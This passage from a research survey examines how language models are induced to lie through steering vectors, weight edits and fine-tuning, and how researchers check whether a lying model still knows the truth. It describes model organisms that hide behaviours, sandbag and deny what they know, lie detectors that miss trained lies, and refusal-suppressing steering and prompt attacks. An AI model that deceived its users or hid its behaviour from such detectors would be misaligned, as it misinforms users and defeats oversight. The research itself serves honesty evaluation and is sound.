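$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \lambda \tau$$

A positive $\lambda$ adds the trained behaviour, and a negative one should remove it. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a larger $\lambda$ has more effect on the target behaviour but is more likely to damage everything else, which is the same trade-off as in steering.

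For lying, the natural vector is the difference between two matched copies, such as Zolfaghari's:

$$\tau_{\text{lie}} = \theta_{\text{wrong}} - \theta_{\text{right}}$$

Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels what both learned, such as the format of the answers, just as subtracting paired activations cancels the topic. It doesn't cancel the effects of the particular examples each copy was trained on, and Zolfaghari's control suggests that these could be large. If training overwrote facts in the "wrong" copy, adding the vector to another model would introduce those errors there too. A useful first test would be to add $\tau_{\text{lie}}$ to the original model and ask it about facts that neither copy was trained on.

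It is also uncertain how well such vectors combine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites 2023 work in which adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialised performance and adding eight kept 91.2%. But it warns that those models were image classifiers with all their weights fine-tuned, not language models with LoRA. The closest evidence here comes from activations, where Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector carried over much of the fine-tuned model's bad behaviour.

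### Editing selected weights without training

Rescaling some of a model's existing weights can also change its behaviour, without any training. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* splits a single MLP matrix into its main directions and changes the strength of the largest. In ten of eleven open models, weakening that direction reduced sycophancy, and strengthening it made the model sycophantic on neutral inputs. The edit induced sycophancy without training on false examples, though sycophancy does not always involve lying.

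Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, built a "falsehood mask" that makes models lie less when told to lie. They start with 25 general-knowledge questions, each asked once with a request for a false answer and once with a request for a true one. For each coordinate $j$ of a matrix's input, they measure its average activity under the two requests, $\bar n_j^F$ and $\bar n_j^T$, and compute

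$$c_j \approx 0.27\,\bar n_j^F - 0.73\,\bar n_j^T$$

With these coefficients, the contrast $c_j$ is positive only if the coordinate is at least 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a falsehood. Activities of 6 and 2 give 0.16, while activities of 5 and 2 give −0.11. Each weight then gets a score, and the edit rescales the top-scoring 4% in each matrix:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\, c_j, \qquad W'_{ij} = (1 + \alpha)\, W_{ij}$$

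Setting $\alpha = -1$ deletes the selected weights, and lower values reverse their sign. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights have a positive contrast, and editing those alone worked as well on Liars' Bench as editing the full 4%.

The test items there order the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. An answer counts as honest if it matches what the unedited model says when asked plainly:

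| Model | Unedited | Told to be honest | Steered | Falsehood mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4% | 81.7% | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 94.4% |

Results for a fifth model, OLMo 2, are inconsistent. In the main comparison, the mask scores higher than the honest prompt on the 7-billion-parameter version, but in a separate analysis of model size, the honest prompt scores 9 to 17 points higher than the mask at that size and above.

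The mask beat steering partly because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues searched more widely for a good mask. For each model, they tried 30 versions of the mask and 15 of steering, and they could choose among five sets of prompts to build the mask. When they used the same set for all models, the mask's lead over the best alternative on Liars' Bench shrank to 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

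The mask did better than steering when the order to lie came in a new format. Each edit was built from one of seven prompt formats, such as an order in the system prompt or in a retrieved document, and tested on the others. Across four models, 95.8% of answers in unfamiliar single-turn formats were honest with the mask, compared with 83.4% with steering. Llama accounts for much of the gap. In its worst combination of formats, 89.4% of answers were honest with the mask and 15.4% with steering. Since the mask changes weights throughout the model and the steering used one layer, the result doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations. In multi-turn conversations, Phi and Falcon were less honest with the mask than without it.

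The mask seems to remove obedience to a certain kind of order more than it removes lying. Masks built from requests for fiction or for an honest mistake reduced lying by 22.2 and 18.3 points, while those built from explicit orders to lie reduced it by only 13.5. Lies prompted by pressure or incentives rather than an order hardly changed. The important weights have their effect as the model processes the order, before it starts to answer. The edit also interferes with harmless requests. Llama's compliance when asked to play a character who holds a false belief fell from 98% to 54%. It was also unclear whether the 12 attention heads that Huan and colleagues ablated in Llama were involved in lying or in following the instruction to lie, but the evidence for instruction-following is much stronger for the mask.

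The reverse edit is a poor way to induce lies. Scaling the selected weights up fourfold ($\alpha = 3$) raised Llama's rate of lying by only about 12 points. It also lowered accuracy on neutral questions by 7 points and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that asking for a lie works better. If the weights mainly transmit an instruction to state a falsehood, amplifying them does little when no such instruction is given. Some of the extra "lies" may also be errors, since accuracy fell.

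### Dishonesty as a side effect

Fine-tuning can make a model dishonest even when no training example shows it lying about what it knows. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and on correct versions of the same material. They measured how often the model deceived on DeceptionBench, which compares a model's answer with its reasoning and its belief. The rate before fine-tuning was 26.9%.

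| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

Every bad dataset led to more deception than its correct counterpart, but two of the six left the model no more deceptive than before fine-tuning.

The effects on MASK were larger. In scenarios where the prompt supplies the relevant facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. Lost knowledge probably does not explain these differences, because the prompt contains the truth. In scenarios that ask for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

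Small amounts of bad training data can make at least some models less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1% bad medical examples into ordinary training data, the MASK honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. More bad data did not always make Llama more deceptive. Its deception rate on DeceptionBench was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. General abilities held up throughout, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

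These models are closer to spontaneous liars than a model trained on "Sydney", because nobody chose their lies and their reason for lying comes from the situation. As with steering vectors, though, the change may affect more than honesty. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as 36 items from questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The models then lied more in a game that rewards deceiving the other player, and their moral judgements also shifted.

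Narrow training doesn't always spread like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes earlier experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. Training on varied tasks in ordinary language led to broader misbehaviour, but training on coding tasks alone led to almost none. Rewarding the results that lying might bring doesn't necessarily produce many more lies either. In one experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fine-tuning agents towards better business outcomes raised their rate of deception by only 2 percentage points. The training was fairly light, with LoRA, modest amounts of data and two random seeds, so heavier training might have a larger effect.

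## Whether the edited model still knows the truth

When an edit makes a model name Sydney as Australia's capital, the model may still know the correct answer and be lying. The edit may instead have changed the model's belief, so that it is mistaken. Or the edit may have made the model output "Sydney" without representing the answer as true or false. The answer is the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the model is lying.

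Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it. They point out that some earlier work requires only that the model hold a contrary belief in some context. A steered model meets that looser standard almost automatically, because steering doesn't change the weights, where "Canberra" is still stored. The stricter standard is the right one for induced lies, but it is much harder to check.

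### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Smith and colleagues classify deception using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators with its body and cannot stop. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat, but only by instinct. A dog may learn to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet so that it can play in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is at the top of the scale because the player acts on a guess about what the opponent will think.

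Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical can show whether it is more like the opossum or the poker player. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Experimenters can test a model the same way, by changing what the listener knows and checking whether the model's false statements change too. In Smith and colleagues' view, the model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice is comparable to the dog.

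Smith and colleagues also discuss a harder case, a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The monitor doesn't catch this, but the model may be planning to hide its bias or may just have a habit of harsh wording. They guess that it is a habit.

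A model's automatic answer can still be a lie if the model represents it as false, since lying does not require intent to mislead. But a model trained to answer falsely when a trigger appears may still represent "Sydney" as wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

It is also unclear whether a model is lying when it treats a scenario as role-play, since it may not be trying to fool anyone. Smith and colleagues showed several models the system prompts from MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that tempt models to lie, and asked whether such prompts were likely in real use. Most of the models judged most of the prompts to be much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often said an AI safety researcher.

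Other prompts seem to change the belief itself. After a MASK scenario, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The same sentence worked after a system prompt with the wording "Pretend you are" Qwen, but not after a plausible system prompt stating that it was Qwen. Two prompts can therefore produce the same false statement but leave the model in different states, and a follow-up question can sometimes distinguish them.

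Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuned model organisms would avoid these problems, but concluded that they mostly don't. Researchers can train a model on documents that treat a falsehood as fact, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, but they still have to test whether the model believes it. Many models trained to lie confess as soon as someone asks, so researchers can also train a model to deny its lies, but a model that never confesses provides less evidence of what it believes. A more promising option is to choose beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says, so that it can deny a belief and still act on it.

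### Which of these problems apply to steering

Steering avoids some of these problems because it can't overwrite a stored fact and doesn't train the model to deny its lies. It also adds no text, so it gives the model no new evidence about its identity or Australia's capital.

The false answers may still be a reflex, which is probably a more serious concern here than with fine-tuning. An ordinary steering vector is the same whoever is asking, so if the answers depend on the listener, that has to come from the rest of the model. A vector that acts just before the answer may only swap one word for another, which may be what happened when QwQ-32B reached the truth in its reasoning and then answered the opposite.

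The role-play problem also applies here, because most dishonesty vectors come from prompts that ask the model to pretend. Adding such a vector could make the model behave as if it were in a story, even when the prompt doesn't contain one.

Steering can also change what a model believes, though in a different way. It leaves "Canberra" in the weights but can interfere with the layers that retrieve it, so the model doesn't know the answer while the vector is on. This may have happened to Galeone and colleagues' steered Llama, which made up answers about things that don't exist.

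### Beliefs under role-play

Researchers usually determine what a model believes by asking it a neutral question and assuming that it would believe the same thing in other contexts. Liars' Bench uses this approach for its 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Liars' Bench definition of belief, which is essentially the same as MASK's.

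In the benchmark's hardest set, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, such as ones about biological weapons, that they could answer elsewhere. Llama 3.3 70B replied "I do not know the answer." 190 times. The benchmark labels 78 of these replies as lies and 112 as honest, so their wording can't be used to tell them apart. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on this set, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues found the same inversion in a Mistral model, where five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

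Al Zami and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge directly in the models' activations. They took 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places, and wrote the same denial of knowledge into the model's reply to each. They subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a direction for knowing the answer while denying that knowledge. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not at all in the fourth.

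This is the kind of evidence the stricter standard calls for, because the signal comes from the denial itself. Topic could confound the result, since a classifier that saw only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. However, a second direction, from better-matched questions, still met all the criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. Even so, a model can know an answer and deny it out of habit, because safety training teaches models to refuse hazardous questions.

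Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. In a related set, the model answers hazardous multiple-choice questions, and a wrong choice can count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama 3.3 70B's samples. It disputed the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies, so some of the supposed lies may have been true.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested role-play on a larger scale. They had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models also answered as ordinary assistants, giving 8,916 responses in total.

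Whether a character's answers are lies depends on whether they are compared with the character's beliefs or the assistant's. A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere, but an assistant playing one may not be. Von Klinski and colleagues compare every answer with the model's "default belief", the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They choose this definition for safety reasons, because a false answer misinforms the user whatever the model's internal reason for giving it. The definition doesn't settle what the model believes while in character.

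Their results do bear on that question. Most earlier probes seemed to work well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, with scores of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But in that test, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt, several probes collapsed:

| Probe, on Llama 3.3 70B | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt |
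|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Trained on characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 |

One cause is that many probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" was correct but broke the formatting rule, while "[11]" was wrong but followed it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance on such items because they classified the answer that followed the rule as the true one.

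To separate truth from obedience, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples for the new probe in which the model is told to answer falsely. The probe's success suggests that true and false answers remain distinguishable inside the model even when it is playing a character, at least by the end of the answer. It doesn't show that the model used this distinction to produce its answer.

### When training changes the belief

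Similar behaviour can also hide very different beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the personas of historical figures such as Darwin and tested claims from their time that are now known to be false, for example that a luminiferous aether carries light. They measured belief in three ways:

- A probe for truth scored each claim on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.
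- A challenge test put the claim in the model's mouth, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."
- A reasoning test asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

For comparison, they ran the same tests on models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from narrow training on bad examples. These models faced false claims on other subjects, such as denials of historical atrocities. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

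| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary persona training made the model speak like Darwin but hardly changed what it represented as true. Emergent misalignment changed that representation much more. Claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them shifted by 0.28, while neutral claims barely moved.

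This means that the models that became dishonest after Hu and colleagues trained them on bad medical advice or similar data may now represent some of their false statements as true. That is unlikely for ordinary facts such as Australia's capital, but more likely for claims tied to harm. Sturgeon and colleagues ran the probe on claims in the user's message, so the measurement does not show what happens when a model makes such a claim itself.

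### Thirteen models with a belief to check

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive. They found limited evidence for most of them that the models believed the opposite of what they said:

| Evidence of belief | Families |
|---|---|
| None beyond the deceptive behaviour | Models that do badly unless given a password; models built for games about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance); AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours |
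| Some, but a learned habit could explain it | Models that hint at a secret word; models that follow an encoded instruction and deny that they can decode it; models that answer wrongly on a trigger |
| Use of the belief in new situations | "Gender Secret" models, which assume the user's gender and deny knowing it |

The sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", according to their developers. The secret-word models were trained on data that left out the word, which rules out simple memorisation, but they could have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret.

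The problem is worse because many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose confessions are poor evidence of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama about four hidden behaviours that it did not have, and it falsely confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

They made their own 13 models by training seven hidden behaviours into each of two Qwen models and dropping one combination that did not lie consistently enough. Some invent academic citations about AI safety, some fail mathematics questions only when they are in English, and some assume that the user is a woman or a man. All of them reason openly about the behaviour but deny it in their answers.

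Cooney and colleagues discarded any training example whose reasoning did not show the belief. This filter alone proves little, because the system prompt used to generate the examples included an instruction to think explicitly about the user's gender whenever it was relevant, and the trained models learned to write such reasoning. The researchers therefore tested the models on new tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was the French translation, where a woman who went to the bakery writes "allée" and a man writes "allé".

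Across such tasks, the gender models showed the trained assumption 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The Liars' Bench model for male users showed it 49% of the time, and an older model for female users assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The models that fail at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some word puzzles of the kind a hedge-fund interviewer might ask.

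The French endings are better evidence than the reasoning, because a model can hardly choose them consistently without using the information it denies having. They don't fully rule out a habit, since the same system prompt also told the model to tailor its answers to the user's gender. But the habit would have to be broad enough to work in unfamiliar tasks, and it would then function much like a belief.

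### Detectors on verified lies

With these models, Cooney and colleagues could test lie detectors on trained lies with more confidence in the labels. They compared the results with prompted lies, in which one of 64 system prompts led a model to answer trivia falsely. Three detectors used activations or output probabilities:

- The Apollo probe, named after the research group behind it, learned from activations under honest and deceptive instructions.
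- The Did-You-Lie probe read the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier looked at how the model answered 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie.

The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers correctly identified. It also gives the ranking score, which does not depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold. Chance is 0.5 for both.

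| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. Ranking scores fell less than accuracy did, so part of the problem is the threshold. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place.

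Some of the detectors fail even without fine-tuning. When Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen the gender prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier performed at chance. These two detectors seem to miss this sort of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop seems to come from fine-tuning.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the whole transcript including the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues had selected their models partly because the reasoning showed the belief, so this score may overstate how much reading the reasoning helps. The same detector scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning before it answers.

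### Checking a belief is already lie detection

The judge's advantage reflects a more general circularity. To label a statement a lie, an experimenter has to show that the model believes the opposite, which already amounts to detecting the lie. Any collection of verified lies will therefore leave out those that no available method can verify. A detector that does well on the collection may still do badly on these, which are the lies that most need detecting.

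One way to avoid the circle is to infer what the model believes from how it was trained. *Telling FIBS* labels some denials as lies because researchers had fine-tuned the model to have the goal it denies. But this assumes that the fine-tuning worked, which Cooney and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt. The inference is safer for well-known facts. A model trained on a vast amount of text surely has "Canberra" stored somewhere as Australia's capital, but it may not have retrieved the name when it answered "Sydney".

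An experimenter could also verify the belief with one kind of evidence and test the detector on another, for example by using the French endings to establish what a model believes and then testing a probe on its denials. This removes the most obvious bias, but perhaps not all of it. Cooney and colleagues suggest that lies one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect.

Steering has a similar circularity, because adding a dishonesty vector moves the activations towards those of lies by construction. Huan and colleagues found that lies, hallucinations and true answers occupy different regions of activation space, but a steered answer could fall among the lies simply because the experimenter put it there. Internal evidence that the model still knows the truth therefore has to come from something other than the vector itself.

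### Four tests for a steered model

Suppose a vector makes a model answer "Sydney". The three explanations predict different results in some tests and the same result in others:

| Test | Lie | Changed belief | Reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | Mentions Canberra and a reason to say something else | Arrives at Sydney | Arrives at Canberra, then the answer flips |
| Same question with the vector removed | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
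| Task that relies on the capital, vector on | Canberra, unless that would expose the lie | Sydney | Canberra |
| Follow-up questions | Depends on what the model stands to gain | Defends Sydney with the vector on | No consistent pattern |

Wang and colleagues' Nestlé transcript is the best example of the reasoning test. In it, the steered model writes the truth and then reasons its way to denying it. However, written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what produced an answer, and many models don't write any.

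Removing the vector and checking whether the model answers correctly is the easiest test, and experimenters run it whenever they check a model's answers without steering, as Nyoma did before trying to induce lies. It is also the least informative test. A correct answer shows that the knowledge is stored, but a model that couldn't retrieve "Canberra" while the vector was on would pass as easily as one that was lying. Experimenters can't switch off a fine-tuning edit so simply, which is why Nyoma needed a separately trained "naive liar" for comparison.

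A task that relies on the denied fact is more revealing, provided the vector stays on. After the model says "Sydney", the experimenter could ask it to plan a trip for someone who wants to watch the Australian parliament. If it books a flight to Canberra, it still has the information. If it books one to Sydney, the result is ambiguous, because a model that was lying carefully would also stay consistent with its first answer. The best tasks let the model use the truth without revealing that it lied, as with the French endings.

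Al Zami and colleagues report a small steering test in which a direction made from deceptive and honest characters led a model to disclose a hidden fact less often. This alone does not show that the model was lying or that it could still use the fact. A direction could have this effect just by making words such as "I do not know" more likely. For lies about knowledge, they found that such directions mostly tracked the wording of a reply.

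Knowledge that a model shows in a separate task may be missing from the conversation where it makes the false statement. Pandey's ablated Gemma model may be an example, because it judged isolated statements as well as before ablation but agreed with users' mistakes far more often.

Researchers with the opposite aim use more demanding tests. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, want a model to sincerely accept a false fact, so they need tests that detect when it is only pretending to. They follow *Believe It or Not* (2025), which measures the depth of a belief by whether the model applies it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally like real knowledge. The tasks include debugging code whose correct fix depends on the fact and estimating a quantity several steps of reasoning away from it.

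They also use a Jacobian lens, an improved logit lens, to convert a middle layer's activations into words. They measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appear while the model processes an answer based on the false fact. In the original model, these words appeared far more than when the prompt contained no false fact. A model fine-tuned on documents about the false fact didn't show this large increase.

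The same measurement would also work on a steered model. If "wrong" and "false" appear as the model says "Sydney", it probably represents the answer as false. A vector made from prompts about lying may itself translate into words like "false", so the experimenter would have to subtract the vector's direct contribution. The experimenter would also have to avoid using the measurement to choose the vector. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to stop citing its prompt as the source of a false fact, and they caution that this made one of their belief tests harder to trust. Trying many vectors and keeping the one that scores best on a knowledge test creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

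Asking follow-up questions with the vector on and off seems to be the least explored of the four tests. With the vector on, a denial means little, because the vector pushes that answer towards dishonesty too. A confession would be more informative. With the vector off, the test has two versions. A program that runs a language model normally stores some results from earlier tokens, which later tokens use through attention. The experimenter can keep the stored results from the steered answer, or discard them and have the unsteered model reprocess the whole conversation.

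The fresh reader can work out that "Sydney" is wrong, but has no information about how the answer was produced. If the model with the stored results answers "yes" to "Did you lie?" more often than the fresh reader does, the steered run must have left behind information beyond the words. That information might only be a trace of the vector. To check, the experimenter could add the same vector while the model reads a true answer, "Canberra", already written into its reply. If the model then answers "yes" just as often, its "yes" is a response to the vector and doesn't show whether the model knew the truth.

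## Whether steered states are artifacts of the edit

A steered model that answers "Sydney" may still encode that Australia's capital is Canberra, but be in a state that no input text could produce. Its answer would then show how the model responds to a disturbance, which may have little to do with how it deceives. Similarly, making someone's arm jerk upwards with an electric current teaches us little about how people decide to raise a hand.

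Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves muscles from outside. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activations as steering. The result is weaker than it sounds, because adding even a tiny vector would rule out an exact match. The more important questions are how far steering takes the model from its natural states and how the later layers respond.

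### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 prompts of one token, 10 billion of two tokens, and so on up to the longest text the model can take. The number of possible prompts is therefore enormous but finite, and each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and token. Activations are vectors of real numbers, so the ones prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, most of which no prompt reaches. Steering moves an activation off one of these points and is very unlikely to land it exactly on another.

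Mishra and colleagues turn this intuition into three theorems about a steered prompt and any other, unsteered prompt:

- If the steering vector is random, the probability that the two activations are equal is zero.
- The same is true if the vector is a mean difference between two groups of prompts, even though such a vector comes from the model's own activations.
- If someone deliberately picks a vector that makes the two activations equal at one token, they will almost surely differ at the next.

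For the mean difference, let $r(\theta)$ be the activation of the prompt before steering, $r'(\theta)$ the activation of the other prompt and $v(\theta)$ the steering vector. All three depend on the model's weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the steered activation and the natural one is

$$g(\theta) = \| r'(\theta) - r(\theta) - v(\theta) \|^2$$

The function $g$ is zero only if the quantities it compares match. A transformer built from smooth components is an analytic function of its weights, so a power series describes it exactly around any point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as $\sin x$ is zero only at isolated points. Finding one choice of weights that makes $g$ positive therefore shows that $g$ is zero only on a set of weights with no volume.

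Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand. In the simplest case, the two activations come from different positions in their prompts, and they switch off everything in the model except the part that encodes position. The vector could then equal the difference between the activations only if every prompt in one group had one particular length and every prompt in the other group had another. Randomly drawn weights thus have zero chance of producing a match for a given pair of prompts, and since there are only finitely many pairs, the chance of any match is also zero. To extend this result to trained models, they cite earlier work in which ordinary training preserved the same property for unsteered prompts.

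The proof assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a group. As written, this assumption fails for most lying prompts, because chat prompts all begin with the same template tokens. The gap is probably easy to fix, since both groups share the template and it cancels in the difference. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

The theorems are about steering and don't carry over directly to other edits. In patching, the experimenter copies an activation from a real prompt, but the tokens around it come from a different run, so the combination may be just as unnatural as a steered state. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and every state the new model enters while reading a prompt is by definition one that a prompt can produce in that model. Such a state may or may not resemble any state of the original model.

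### Searching for the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, so the searches did not involve lying.

Mishra and colleagues' main tool, an algorithm called SipIt, recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered ones it always failed at the first token. When they instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

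The failure at the first token is less informative than it seems, because an activation at that position depends on only one token. The search therefore tests whether any single token has exactly the same effect as the vector. It could not have found an instruction like "Tell a lie", which takes several tokens.

They therefore also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama began to comply, as it does under steering. But the more examples they added, the further its activations moved from the steered ones. Even when they had Llama copy a steered answer word for word, the activations didn't match. So text and steering can produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

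Distance may exaggerate how different these states are, because 64 examples change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that ordinary distance weights all 4,096 dimensions of a Llama activation equally, although most directions barely affect the output.

A comparison of attacks gives better evidence that steering can do things text can't. Llama-3-8B answered 93% of harmful requests without refusing when it was forced to begin its reply with "Here", and 99% when it was steered. Mishra and colleagues also tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. Forcing it to begin with "Here" never worked, but steering still worked 91% of the time. This was only one text attack, and a better one might have worked. Still, a model that resisted every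 instruction and incentive to lie might still lie when steered, and those lies would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Close misses and distant ones

In the two-number example of capital cities, adding the mean difference (4, 0) to Australia's honest activation gave (6, 2), which is exactly the lying activation for Brazil. An exact match is possible only because the example uses small whole numbers. With real activations the result might be (6.01, 2.03), which matches no prompt's activation but is only 0.03 from a natural lying state. Adding three times the vector gives (14, 2), about 7 from the nearest lying activation. The theorems apply equally to both edits, and also to adding a vector of length 0.000001, which would never change an answer.

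A bound on the distance between steered activations and the nearest natural ones would be useful, but Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work. Even such a bound wouldn't settle whether steered states are artifacts of the edit, because some small changes in activations have large effects.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how abruptly a model's output responds to changes in a steering vector along different directions. They tested three models on sentiment, toxicity, refusal and sycophancy. The 15 most sensitive directions usually held only 1–5% of a vector's squared length, yet accounted for a disproportionate share of its effect on the next word. This component mostly made steering worse. Steering with it alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the setting. Removing it left a vector that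 was close to the original (cosine similarity of at least 0.974 in typical settings) and steered better in all 25 tests of open-ended writing.

A steering vector can have a small component that mainly disturbs the model and a large one that produces most of the intended effect. Azizi and colleagues did not test lying, but their correction would be easy to apply to a dishonesty vector. If the steered model still gave fluent false answers after the correction, disturbance alone would be a less likely explanation for them. If the false answers disappeared, they probably depended on the most erratic part of the edit.

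### Finding text that imitates a vector

If some text has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, it matters less that no text matches it exactly. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for such text with a method called ActGCG. Akar added a vector at four layers of a model and recorded the resulting activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. Akar then searched for 20 tokens to place after the user's message that would bring the unsteered model's activations as close as possible to the recorded ones. The search started from a row of x's and replaced one token at a time, for 250 steps.

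With a vector for answering in German, the text worked on 87% to 100% of 30 English prompts, depending on the model. It did less well with a vector that suppresses refusal. The results for Gemma-2-2B, the model on which Akar also tested the vectors directly, were:

| Measure of success | Vector | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Avoids refusal phrases | 81.8% | 90.9% |
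| Gives a harmful answer | 50.0% | 27.3% |

Mishra and colleagues' theorems allow this, because Akar required only an approximate match at a few tokens. The reverse also worked for German. When Akar averaged the changes that the optimised texts made to the activations and added that average as a vector, Gemma answered in German 80% of the time. At least for German, the steering vector seems to approximate a change that text can cause.

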